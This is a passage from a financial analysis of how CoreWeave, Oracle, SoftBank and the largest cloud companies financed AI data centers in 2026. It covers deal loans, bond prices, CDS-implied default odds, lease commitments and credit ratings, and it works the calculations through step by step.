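CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter was $2.6 billion. (Edwards gives $4.6 billion, the figure for the first half of the year.) The company lost only $49 million before interest, but net interest of $640 million brought the net loss to $626 million. Much of its operating cost was depreciation, which uses no cash at the time. Without depreciation, stock-based pay and a few smaller items, it earned $1.5 billion, or 2.4 times its interest bill.

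CoreWeave could pay its interest, but its operations didn't bring in enough cash to pay for its growth. In the first half of the year, they generated $3.7 billion, while the company spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment.

CoreWeave's revenue also came from very few customers. The top three, which include Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 72% of second-quarter revenue. OpenAI has committed up to about $22.4 billion over several years, according to the newsletter longyield. Meta committed up to $14.2 billion in September 2025 and added $21 billion in April 2026. Some of these companies are building their own data centers, as longyield pointed out, and may need less from CoreWeave when their contracts end.

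### How a customer's payment reaches the bondholders

CoreWeave finances many of its large contracts separately through subsidiaries, as it did with the OpenAI contract in 2025. Each subsidiary takes out a delayed-draw term loan, in which lenders commit a maximum amount at the start and the subsidiary borrows in stages as it buys equipment.

CoreWeave had seven such loans by the fall of 2026. They finance between 60% and 90% of the equipment's cost, according to a comparison of the agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The newest loan covers up to 70%, so if a subsidiary buys $1 billion of chips under it, the subsidiary can borrow $700 million and the parent has to provide the other $300 million.

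Once the machines are running, the customer's fees go into an account reserved for that deal. The cash goes first toward the deal's own loan, and the parent can use only what remains. Lenders also require a safety margin. For the $2.6 billion loan CoreWeave closed in August, the subsidiary's available cash must be at least 1.35 times the interest and principal due, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

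Suppose a subsidiary has $150 million left after running costs and owes its lenders $100 million. The ratio is 1.5, and the parent receives $50 million. If a technical problem or a renegotiated contract cuts the $150 million by 13%, to $130 million, the lenders still get their $100 million, but the parent's share falls 40%, to $30 million. The ratio is now 1.3, which is below the minimum. Loan agreements often let lenders hold back the remaining cash when that happens, and the parent would then get nothing.

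The parent's bondholders cannot claim a subsidiary's chips or contract until the subsidiary has repaid its own lenders. Bond analysts call this structural subordination. It doesn't matter much while every deal runs smoothly, but the parent takes the first losses on any deal.

Guarantees make the bondholders' position worse. The parent guarantees all of the deal loans except the $8.5 billion loan from March and part of one other. If a subsidiary could not repay a guaranteed loan, its lenders would take the equipment and then claim any shortfall from the parent, in competition with the bondholders. On June 30, lenders had the right to claim repayment from the parent on about $31 billion of the $35 billion of debt on CoreWeave's balance sheet.

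If CoreWeave accepts a lower price or a shorter term from a customer whose contract backs one of its older loans, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it. The missing money then has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the parent. The August loan carries a similar risk because it runs about two years longer than the contracts behind it and the parent has guaranteed it.

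### The parent's growing share

The table separates the deal loans from the rest of CoreWeave's debt, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Cape Fear Advisors. Other debt is what remains of the $35.6 billion, and the September total includes the same amount, on the assumption that it did not change.

| Debt | June 30 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven deal loans | 13.6 | 17.6 |
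| Credit from equipment suppliers, owed by the parent | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Parent's bank credit line | 0 | 1.2 |
| Convertible notes due 2033 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Other debt, mostly the parent's earlier bonds and convertible notes | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Total | 35.6 | About 47.7 |

(Convertible notes are bonds that investors can exchange for shares.) CoreWeave's debt grew by about a third in the three months before the sell-off, and two-thirds of the increase was outside the deal loans. Investors did not see the full September figures until November, but they knew how fast the company was building. Its capital expenditure reached $14.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the cash shortfall at $7.5 billion. The shortfall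 was smaller than the capital expenditure, presumably because CoreWeave had not yet paid for all of the equipment.

Repayment dates matter as much as the total. Over the same quarter, the principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of this is outside the deal loans, which would leave the parent to repay about $4.7–6.8 billion that year.

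At the second quarter's pace, CoreWeave earns about $6.0 billion a year before depreciation and interest, and pays $2.6 billion in interest. The remaining $3.5 billion is far less than $11.0 billion. Revenue is growing very fast, so 2027 should be much better, but the growth depends on equipment CoreWeave still has to buy, largely with money it still has to raise. Investors who doubt it can raise the money therefore have reason to doubt the growth too.

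CoreWeave was not necessarily about to run out of cash in October. It had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of June and could draw another $10 billion under existing loans, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). But such loans can generally be used only to fund equipment for a particular contract, so they are of limited use for repaying old bonds.

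### Three bonds and a swap

Reports of CoreWeave's "bonds" in October and November refer to at least three different issues.

The most widely quoted price is for CoreWeave's 9.75% bonds, which traded at 81 cents on the dollar on October 14. CoreWeave sold them in April, when investors were eager to lend. It planned to sell $1.25 billion of them and enlarged the sale as orders came in, according to The Information.

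In June CoreWeave sold €2 billion of six-year bonds yielding 8.5% and $1.25 billion of six-year bonds yielding 9.625%, according to *CoreWeave AI Funding Goes Global With Euro Junk-Bond Deal* (Gonzalez, Ruckin and Freitas, 2026). (EconoTimes gives 9.675% for the dollar bonds, which looks like a slip.) Phillips and Peck reported a yield above 15% for October 14, which seems to refer to these bonds because their chart shows a bond due in July 2032.

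The third issue dates from July 2025. It pays 9%, falls due in 2031 and accounts for the worst prices of late November.

| Date | Bond or swap | Price or yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | Five-year CDS | About 547 basis points |
| October 12 | Five-year CDS | Almost 881 basis points |
| October 14 | April 2026 bonds | 81 cents, yield above 15% |
| October 15 | Five-year CDS | About 1,100–1,200 basis points |
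| November 6 | June 2026 dollar bonds | Yield above 16% |
| November 24 | July 2025 bonds | 76.6 cents |
| November 25 | July 2025 bonds | Yield of 18% |
| November 25 | Five-year CDS | 1,314 basis points, a record |

The top of the October 15 range comes from *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026), a post on a small market blog that also reported some bonds trading in the mid-70s that day. The November 6 yield comes from *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), and the record CDS price comes from *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026).

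Edwards linked the fall in the shares on October 14 to a post on X by the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya that showed a chart of CoreWeave's bond yield reaching 15%. The post may have drawn more shareholders' attention to the bonds, but it did not start the bonds' fall.

Rating agencies were more optimistic than traders. S&P rated CoreWeave in the B category, a step above CCC. "They're rated higher but they're trading more like triple-C," Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch.

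### From 81 cents to a 15% yield

A buyer of the April bonds at 81 cents on the dollar pays $81 and is promised $9.75 a year plus $100 at maturity. If the bonds have five years left, which fits the reported price and yield, the $19 gain adds $3.80 a year to the coupon, for a total of $13.55 a year. The investment's value averages about $90.50 as it rises from $81 to $100, so the annual return is roughly 13.55 / 90.50, or 15.0%.

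For an exact answer, each payment has to be discounted for the time until it arrives. American corporate bonds usually pay half the coupon every six months, which here means ten payments of $4.875. The yield *y* is the rate at which all the payments together are worth today's price:

81 = 4.875 / (1 + *y*/2) + 4.875 / (1 + *y*/2)^2 + … + 104.875 / (1 + *y*/2)^10

The solution is about 15.3%. At that rate, the ten coupons are worth about $33 today and the final $100 about $48.

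A yield of 15.3% was about ten percentage points higher than that of 10-year Treasuries, but investors would earn it only if CoreWeave made every payment. Many who bought at 81 cents must have expected a lower return on average, because they knew CoreWeave might miss some payments.

### From a CDS price to the odds of default

A CDS price can be turned into a probability of default with two short formulas. Let *s* be the annual price as a share of the debt insured, and *R* the recovery rate, the share of the debt that creditors get back after a default. The seller of the insurance loses 1 − *R* if the company defaults. If the chance of default is *h* a year, the seller's expected loss is about *h* × (1 − *R*) a year. A seller who wants only to break even charges exactly that, so:

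*h* = *s* / (1 − *R*)

The company survives five years only if it avoids default the whole time. With a constant *h*, the probability of that is exp(−5*h*), and the probability of default within five years is:

*P* = 1 − exp(−5*h*)

The price of CoreWeave's CDS passed 1,038 basis points in mid-October. At that price, and with a recovery rate of 40%, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, *h* = 0.1038 / 0.60 = 0.173, or 17.3% a year, and *P* = 1 − exp(−0.865) = 0.58. The implied chance of default within five years is about 58%.

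The same method gives 37% for the end of June, 52% for October 12 and 67% for November 25. Prior reported 68% for the last date. Ehsan also mentioned an estimate above 70%, which may be based on a different assumption about recovery.

That assumption makes a large difference. A price of 1,038 basis points implies a 48% chance of default if creditors would recover only 20% of what they are owed, and a 73% chance if they would recover 60%. CoreWeave's bondholders rank behind so many other lenders that they might well recover less than 40%. Default would then be less likely than the standard calculation suggests, but they would lose more if it happened.

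The formulas also assume that the seller charges only enough to break even. Most sellers charge more, because CoreWeave is most likely to default in a slump that also hurts other AI companies, when the seller would be losing money on many investments at once. The formulas wrongly count this extra charge, called the risk premium, as a higher chance of default.

If half of the 1,038 basis points were risk premium, only 519 would cover expected losses, and the five-year odds of default would fall from 58% to 35%. The true share is unknown, but it is generally smaller for a distressed company than for a safe one, so half may be too high. Demand for the insurance can also raise its price. The bond manager Craig Manchuck called CoreWeave a "bellwether for AI sentiment", and investors with other AI debt may have bought insurance on CoreWeave as a rough hedge for all their AI holdings.

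The rise in the odds of default from 37% to 58% in less than four months is good evidence that investors had become much more worried about CoreWeave. It is weaker evidence that the company is more likely than not to default, because the odds are best read as a price rather than a forecast.

### Does the backlog cover the debt?

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff in an October 14 memo that sometimes "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally," according to Phillips and Peck. The company mainly argued that its backlog, about $104 billion at the end of June, more than covered its debts.

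Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, a fund that owns CoreWeave shares, made the same case to Edwards, saying that the contracts are take-or-pay and that customers such as Microsoft are very unlikely to go bankrupt. A strong customer does remove much of the risk, but CoreWeave's own definition makes the backlog conditional on delivering the service and having it available. At the end of June, CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of power in use out of 3.7 gigawatts contracted, so it still had to bring more than half into service.

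CoreWeave also can't use all of its revenue to pay lenders. In the second quarter it kept 59% of revenue after running costs, before interest, tax and depreciation. At that margin, $104 billion of backlog would produce about $61 billion. Customers had already paid $9.7 billion for services CoreWeave had yet to provide, which leaves about $52 billion of cash to come.

This rough calculation supports the company's claim in a narrow sense, since $52 billion is more than $35.6 billion. But the $52 billion also has to cover years of interest and the equipment needed to deliver the rest of the backlog. CoreWeave also expected to earn 41% of the backlog, or about $43 billion, by the end of 2028, while some of its debt falls due much sooner. The backlog grew to $132.5 billion by the end of September, which increased the amount of equipment CoreWeave would have to buy.

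### The November funding plan

CoreWeave tried to answer the refinancing question when it reported its third-quarter results on November 10. Intrator said that the company would not sell unsecured bonds at current yields and did not need to. Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said this applied to the parent company's unsecured debt through 2027. Deal loans, customer prepayments, supplier credit and CoreWeave's own cash flow would cover most of its needs.

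The pledge is a clear change from the first nine months of the year, when the parent raised $14.5 billion from bonds and convertible notes. It helps existing bondholders because no new unsecured lenders will compete with them for repayment. But it applies only "at current yields," and at 15% or more CoreWeave could hardly have afforded to sell many bonds anyway. It also leaves open how the parent will repay its existing debt. Not all investors were persuaded, and one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

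CoreWeave's spending may slow, which would make the plan easier to carry out. The company expected capital expenditure of $37–39 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Ehsan puts the total for the first nine months at $30.65 billion. If both figures count spending the same way, $6–8 billion was left for the fourth quarter, about half of what CoreWeave spent in the third.

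Customer prepayments are the largest new source of money. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. As 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) points out, this money does not appear as debt. But it obliges CoreWeave to provide computing capacity later without further payment.

Prepayments therefore reduce the risk that CoreWeave runs out of cash in 2027, but they also reduce the cash it receives afterward. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's operations produced cash only because customers paid $2.1 billion in advance.

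### Who gains from the loan backed by Meta?

Two weeks after the call, banks were preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion at 7–7.5%, while CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded 18%. The loan would pay for chips that CoreWeave rents to Meta at a data center in Dalton, Georgia. Contracts with Meta also back the $8.5 billion March loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

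Both rates can make sense. The new lenders have a claim on the chips and on Meta's fees, and the subsidiary repays them in installments. The loan also has an investment-grade rating, so insurers that cannot buy junk-rated debt can invest in it. Owners of the 2031 bonds have no collateral and must wait until 2031 for their principal.

CoreWeave announced the final terms on December 7. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that the loan of up to $4.35 billion charged interest of 3 percentage points over the SOFR benchmark, compared with 2.25 points for the March loan. Even lenders with a claim on Meta's fees now wanted 0.75 points more than they had accepted nine months earlier. That increase was small compared with what happened to the unsecured bonds.

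The loan both helps and hurts existing bondholders. Its lenders have no recourse to the parent, so if the Dalton project fails, they cannot compete with the bondholders for the parent's other assets. If the Meta contract earns more than the loan costs, the surplus goes to the parent. But Meta, one of CoreWeave's most reliable customers, now pays into an account from which the new lenders take their share first. The subsidiary's low borrowing rate also does not lower the rate at which the parent could refinance its own bonds.

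The shares that CoreWeave sold at the same time are better for bondholders, who gain protection because shareholders are paid only after all lenders. Jane Street, a trading firm and CoreWeave customer, agreed to buy $3 billion of shares with warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. CoreWeave raised about $650 million more by selling shares on the open market. As a result, each existing share now represents a smaller part of the company.

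Investors did not treat the November plan as a rescue. CoreWeave's CDS reached its record 15 days after the company presented the plan, and the July 2025 bonds fell to their lowest price since their sale. Other news also affected those prices, so they don't isolate investors' reaction to the plan, and they predate the December share sale. The $3.65 billion from that sale equals half to three-quarters of the principal that Cape Fear Advisors counted as due in 2027 outside the deal loans. It will protect bondholders only to the extent that CoreWeave keeps it to repay debt instead of spending it on the parent's share of the next chip order.

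## How heavily have Oracle, SoftBank and the largest cloud companies borrowed?

Oracle owes about three and a half times as much as CoreWeave, and Amazon has more bonds outstanding than Oracle, but neither Oracle's nor Amazon's debt fell to distressed prices in October. Lenders care less about the size of a debt than about the earnings available to repay it. A common measure is debt divided by EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The ratio is below 1 for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, according to Ranganathan in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, an August Reuters article. Oracle's ratio was about 4.3 in May, and CoreWeave's second-quarter earnings imply a ratio of about 6, so by this measure Oracle is much closer to CoreWeave than to Amazon.

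Most of the Oracle figures below come from Oracle (2026), the company's results for the quarter that ended on August 31. The figure for its future leases comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns a large stake in OpenAI, measures its debt against the value of its investments rather than against its earnings. The SoftBank figures come from 袁 (2026), *孙正义的保险丝快断了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

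| | Oracle | SoftBank | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $125.3 billion (August 31) | 13% of the value of its investments (June 30) | Less than 1 × EBITDA at each | $35.6 billion (June 30) |
| Leases | $288 billion not yet begun | – | – | $16.5 billion already begun |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion (year to May) | At least −$6 billion (forecast of net cash flow, year to March 2027) | Negative at all but Microsoft (third quarter) | −$10.4 billion (first half) |
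| Credit rating | BBB− (S&P), Baa2 (Moody's), BBB (Fitch) | Junk | Investment grade | B category (S&P) |
| Five-year CDS before the sell-off | 261 basis points (October 8) | Below 400 | About 80 (early August) | 881 (October 12) |
| Five-year CDS during or after it | 385 (December 4) | 432 (October 19) | – | About 1,100 (October 15) |

### Oracle's debt and leases

Oracle became known for database software, which needs little equipment, but it also rents out computing capacity, which needs a great deal. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its capital expenditure was $55.7 billion, or 83% of revenue, while its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash.

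In February Oracle said it would raise up to $50 billion of debt and equity and did not expect to sell bonds beyond that in 2026. It raised $30 billion within days and sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer. Those amounts add up to the full $50 billion, but in November Oracle prepared to sell another $10 billion of bonds.

The share sale helped Oracle reduce its debt from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion between May and August. Free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5.4 billion, and would have been minus $16.8 billion without the $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance. Oracle's accounts list these payments as prepayments with a "significant financing component", meaning customers paid so early that they were partly lending Oracle money. Like CoreWeave, Oracle now has to provide capacity that these payments have already covered.

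Rent is a larger worry for Oracle than interest, which it can still pay easily. Before depreciation, stock-based pay and a few smaller items, Oracle earned about eight times its interest bill that quarter, compared with 2.4 times at CoreWeave.

Oracle leases many of its data centers from developers who build them to order. At the end of November 2025, it had committed to pay $248 billion under leases that had not yet begun, generally lasting 15 to 19 years, according to a filing quoted by TechRadar. By the end of August 2026, the figure was $288 billion. American accounting rules keep these commitments off the balance sheet until the tenant gets the building, so the $125.3 billion of debt doesn't include them.

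Spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, the $288 billion in rent is $15–19 billion a year, about half or more of the cash Oracle's operations produced last fiscal year. Oracle expects new customers' fees to cover the rent, but its customer contracts run for up to five years. If every customer left after five years and Oracle found no replacements, it would still owe roughly $190–210 billion. That is an extreme case, but it explains why Andrew Chang, an analyst at S&P, told Reuters that the mismatch between the lengths of the leases and the customer contracts was an "absolutely key risk". David Gonzales of Moody's pointed out that Oracle also can't sell a leased building or borrow against it.

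### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Oracle's backlog was $638 billion in May and $664 billion in August. OpenAI accounted for about half of the May figure, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of S&P's July report. That is about $320 billion, more than six times OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion in November. OpenAI has several years to pay, but it will need much higher revenue or much more money from investors.

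S&P worried that OpenAI might fail to pay while Oracle's leases continued. Oracle would then have to find other tenants, perhaps at lower prices. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own work, but Oracle has much less work of its own, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. S&P also noted that SpaceX had begun leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet and that Meta might do something similar. In a slump, Oracle would compete for tenants with companies that could afford to charge less.

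None of this had happened by the summer. S&P acknowledged that demand was strong and that customers kept signing contracts even after Oracle began asking for money up front. Prepayments also reduce what Oracle would lose if a customer failed. Oracle expected customers to cover up to $25 billion of the $90–95 billion it planned to spend in the fiscal year to May 2027.

### One notch above junk

On July 9, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The agency had expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be $60 billion for the year and admitted it had underestimated how much the AI business would need. It raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion.

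PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion of future leases to its calculation of Oracle's debt. The published ratios can't include all of those leases yet, because they would raise Oracle's debt to about 13 times its EBITDA, and by Chang's measure the ratio was 3.6 in May. Presumably the leases are counted as the buildings open and start to earn revenue.

Chang expected the ratio to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years and said that S&P could downgrade Oracle again if the ratio stayed above 4.5. Oracle would reach that limit if its debt matched the forecast and its earnings fell about 2% short, though a brief breach would not necessarily lead to a downgrade. S&P could also act if it no longer expected Oracle's free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029. Koharki argued in Fortune that the agency had already been too generous (*S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers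 don't support that call*, 2026).

The other two agencies rate Oracle one notch higher. Moody's warned in February that the debt ratio could temporarily approach 5, and on November 2 it affirmed its Baa2 rating with a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch affirmed its BBB rating the same day with a stable outlook. It considered Oracle's finances flexible enough, citing more than $37 billion of cash and securities, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). So the agencies had not become more pessimistic after the October sell-off, although investors had.

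If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, its bonds would drop out of a widely followed Bloomberg index of US corporate debt, and funds that follow the index would have to sell them. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the index in July, second only to Amazon among non-financial companies, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. The index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a further cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, called a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

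Even the July cut to Oracle's rating obliged the company to post more collateral with a Wisconsin electricity company for power that may not arrive until mid-2028, according to 杨's *甲骨文CDS利差创历史新高*, which covers a later report by Tyler. The interest rate on a $10 billion credit line also depends on Oracle's rating.

### Oracle's shares and bonds

Oracle's shares halved to $129 between June and early August, a much larger drop than the 8.8% they lost on October 14. On December 4 they fell another 7.8%, to their lowest level in more than three years, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was well below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

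Oracle's bonds also fell. Its ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5% in July. By December 4, its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

The price of a very long bond can fall a long way because of a modest rise in yields, without investors expecting a default. In early October, Oracle bonds due in 2056 traded at about 82 cents on the dollar and yielded just over 8.3%. A week later, CoreWeave's April bonds traded at almost the same price but yielded more than 15%. For each $100 of face value, a buyer of the CoreWeave bonds would gain nearly $4 a year as they approached maturity, while a buyer of the Oracle bonds would gain $18 over 30 years, or 60 cents a year.

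### Taking one deal apart: Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data-center campus in New Mexico and part of Stargate, the building program that OpenAI and SoftBank launched in January 2025. Oracle agreed to lease the campus. The developers used that agreement to borrow about $18 billion from roughly 20 banks in 2025, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026).

The money moves in a similar way to CoreWeave's deal loans, but with the borrower and the main customer further apart:

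1. The banks lend to the developers, who build the campus and owe the $18 billion.
2. Oracle moves in, installs its equipment and pays rent.
3. The developers use the rent to repay the banks.
4. Oracle pays the rent from what OpenAI and other customers pay for computing.

Oracle owes rent on the building but did not borrow the $18 billion, so that sum never appears among its debts. Until the lease begins, the rent commitment appears only in the notes to Oracle's accounts, as part of a total like the $288 billion. Once the lease begins, the value of the remaining rent goes onto the balance sheet as a lease liability, on a separate line from debt. The banks still depend on Oracle, even though their loan is not to Oracle, because a huge building in the desert is worth much less without a tenant.

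The arrangement came under strain on September 24, when news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. Oracle used the notice, which invokes events outside a company's control, to reserve the right to delay its payments. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans in the summer. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and the notice did not cancel the lease.

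At 7% interest on the full $18 billion, a year's delay would cost the developers about $1.3 billion. If Oracle's rent also started a year late, they would need to find that money elsewhere. Investors saw this risk, and spreads on the debt of other data centers with Oracle as a future tenant jumped that morning before narrowing somewhat by the end of the day.

The notice was arguably good news for Oracle's own bondholders. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, pointed out that nobody wants to pay rent on a building that doesn't exist yet. Barclays judged the episode neutral for Oracle's credit because a later opening also delays chip purchases.

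Tyler disagreed, arguing that a delay postpones Oracle's revenue as well as its spending, without reducing the total it has to spend. If Jupiter and a delayed campus in Wisconsin both opened in 2028, Oracle would have to fill them with chips and start paying rent on them within a few quarters. A $9.4 billion construction loan for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, also comes due that year. The loan requires only interest payments until then, so the borrower will have to refinance the full amount with long-term debt, at an interest rate that depends on Oracle's credit.

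Tyler put the construction debt tied to Oracle's data centers at about $79 billion, including about $33 billion for Jupiter and the Wisconsin campus. The total is almost two-thirds as much as Oracle's own debt. Some of it is linked to Oracle even more directly than the Jupiter loans seem to be. RD Michigan Property Owner, the company behind a campus in Michigan, issued $14 billion of debt whose terms explicitly mention Oracle's credit rating.

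On November 23 Oracle said that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, including financing from suppliers. This answers part of the concern raised by Tyler, who had estimated that Oracle might need two more large bond sales by the middle of 2028 even if customers prepaid another $40 billion. But even if Oracle can build what OpenAI ordered, OpenAI may still be unable to pay for it.

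### SoftBank's bet on OpenAI

SoftBank's exposure comes from its stake in OpenAI, and it has no data-center rent comparable to Oracle's. By early October it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion that month, for a stake of about 13%. To help pay for this, SoftBank borrowed $11.87 billion in September, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). It also sold bonds with coupons of up to 9.75%, the same rate CoreWeave paid in April.

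SoftBank's investment in OpenAI has been very profitable on paper. In October, OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 13% stake worth about $160 billion. OpenAI had originally hoped for $1.4 trillion, which would have made the stake worth about $20 billion more. But SoftBank can't easily use these gains to pay interest, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange and OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends while it still needs investors' money.

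SoftBank's preferred measure of its debt is the loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its investments. The ratio was 13% at the end of June, and SoftBank aims to keep it below 25%. If its net debt stayed the same, its investments could lose nearly half their value before the ratio reached 25%. For example, net debt of $13 is 13% of investments worth $100 and 25% of investments worth $52.

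More borrowing uses up this room quickly. If SoftBank borrows another $10 and invests it, it has $23 of debt and $110 of investments, for a ratio of 21%. A fall of only 16% in the value of its investments would then take the ratio to the limit. In October, SoftBank was discussing such purchases, including more OpenAI shares and a takeover of Allied Universal, an American security company worth tens of billions of dollars.

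The 13% figure was also out of date by then. SoftBank measured it on June 30, close to the peak in AI shares, and its own share price had since fallen by more than half. The reported value of its OpenAI stake changes mainly when OpenAI raises money, so the ratio can look comfortable for months while the price a buyer would pay for the stake is falling.

Loans secured on shares are stricter, because a fall in the share price can force the borrower to repay early or pledge more shares. SoftBank has long borrowed against its holdings, including its shares in the chip designer Arm. Terms vary, but suppose a $40 loan is secured on $100 of shares and may not exceed half their value. If the shares fall to $70, the borrower has to repay $5 or pledge another $10 of shares. SoftBank would have to do this while its other investments were losing value and its own shares had become a poor way to raise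 cash. If it sold some of the pledged shares to repay the loan, it could lower their price further.

SoftBank went through something similar in 2022, when its Vision Fund lost more than $24 billion in six months. It stopped most new investment and raised cash by selling shares in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. That worked because Alibaba's shares were easy to sell and did not depend on the same bets as the rest of the portfolio. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, said in October that SoftBank used to spread its bets widely but now concentrates them on a single outcome.

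The price of credit default swaps (CDS) on SoftBank's debt passed 400 basis points in the week of the sell-off and reached 432 on October 19, its highest since November 2022, according to *软银信用风险飙至近四年最高* (周, 2026). That was more than 130 points above the price for Nissan, the next highest among major Japanese companies. James Athey, a bond manager at Marlborough, said SoftBank would not be his first choice even among high-yield bonds.

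### Why the biggest cloud companies can borrow more cheaply

The hyperscalers account for much more of the new debt than any neocloud. The Bank of England's estimate of over $305 billion of AI-related bond sales in 2026 includes Oracle, which raised about $25 billion from bonds in February and planned to sell another $10 billion in November. If the Bank counted all of those bonds, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for the remaining $270 billion or so. In February, Bank of America's researchers called the lack of clarity about how much hyperscalers would borrow "the key risk going into 2026" (Fortune, 2026).

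Lenders nevertheless charged the four companies much less than Oracle. In early August, insurance against default cost around 80 basis points for the four and had recently reached 215 for Oracle. The main reason is the four companies' existing profits. If a company with EBITDA of $150 billion borrows another $50 billion, its ratio of debt to EBITDA rises by about 0.33. The same loan would have raised Oracle's ratio by about 1.7 in May, and CoreWeave's by more than 8.

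The four companies can also slow their building without going out of business. If AI revenue disappoints, Amazon still has its retail business and Meta its advertising, and the four can cut capital expenditure and use the savings to repay debt. CoreWeave has to keep building to earn the revenue in its backlog, which it needs to repay its lenders. Oracle is somewhere in between, because its software business is large and profitable but it has committed to paying so much rent.

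But low default risk doesn't protect investors from losses. A 30-year Amazon bond loses value if spreads rise by half a percentage point, even if nobody doubts Amazon will pay. The companies have $305 billion of bonds to sell in a year, and may have to offer higher yields to find enough buyers. The four have also committed to rent data centers that haven't been built yet, so their reported debt, like Oracle's, understates what they owe.

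### Fear or routine hedging?

The same formula that gave CoreWeave a 58% chance of default within five years gives Oracle about 20% on October 8 and 27% on December 4, and SoftBank 30% on October 19, again assuming that creditors would recover 40%. A 20% chance of default would be unusually high for a company that three agencies rated investment grade. The agencies may have been slow to lower their ratings, or many buyers of the insurance may not have expected Oracle to default.

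The banks that helped finance Project Jupiter, for example, lent an average of about $900 million each. A bank in that group may also have lent to other Oracle data centers and to Oracle itself. Banks limit how much they can lose on any one company, so it may have to insure some of its exposure to Oracle before it can make another loan, even if it thinks Oracle is financially sound. If lenders insured a tenth of the $79 billion of construction debt tied to Oracle, they would need about $8 billion of protection.

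Weekly trading in CDS on AI-related companies, including Oracle and Nvidia, averaged less than $2 billion in July and more than $9 billion in September, according to 袁's article. Such fast growth fits the explanation that lenders are hedging, because they had only recently built up so much exposure. Investors also buy protection on Oracle's debt to insure against trouble elsewhere in AI. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley told Fortune in February that worries about Oracle's ability to pay would be an early sign of nervousness about AI in general. On October 15, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that more investors were buying protection on both CoreWeave and Oracle.

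Routine hedging doesn't seem to fully explain why insurance on Oracle's debt became expensive, because the bonds weakened too. On December 4, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded about 3.5 percentage points more than US government bonds, close to the 3.85 points that insurance cost. Buyers of the bonds, who had no loans to hedge, wanted nearly as much compensation as sellers of the insurance. The two prices influence each other, since a dealer who sells insurance may bet against the bonds to limit its own risk. But the cost of insurance rose by 0.21 points that day, after bad news about Oracle's largest customer. Banks' lending limits did not change then, so fear seems a much more likely cause of the jump than routine hedging.

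## Why did chip stocks fall so far?

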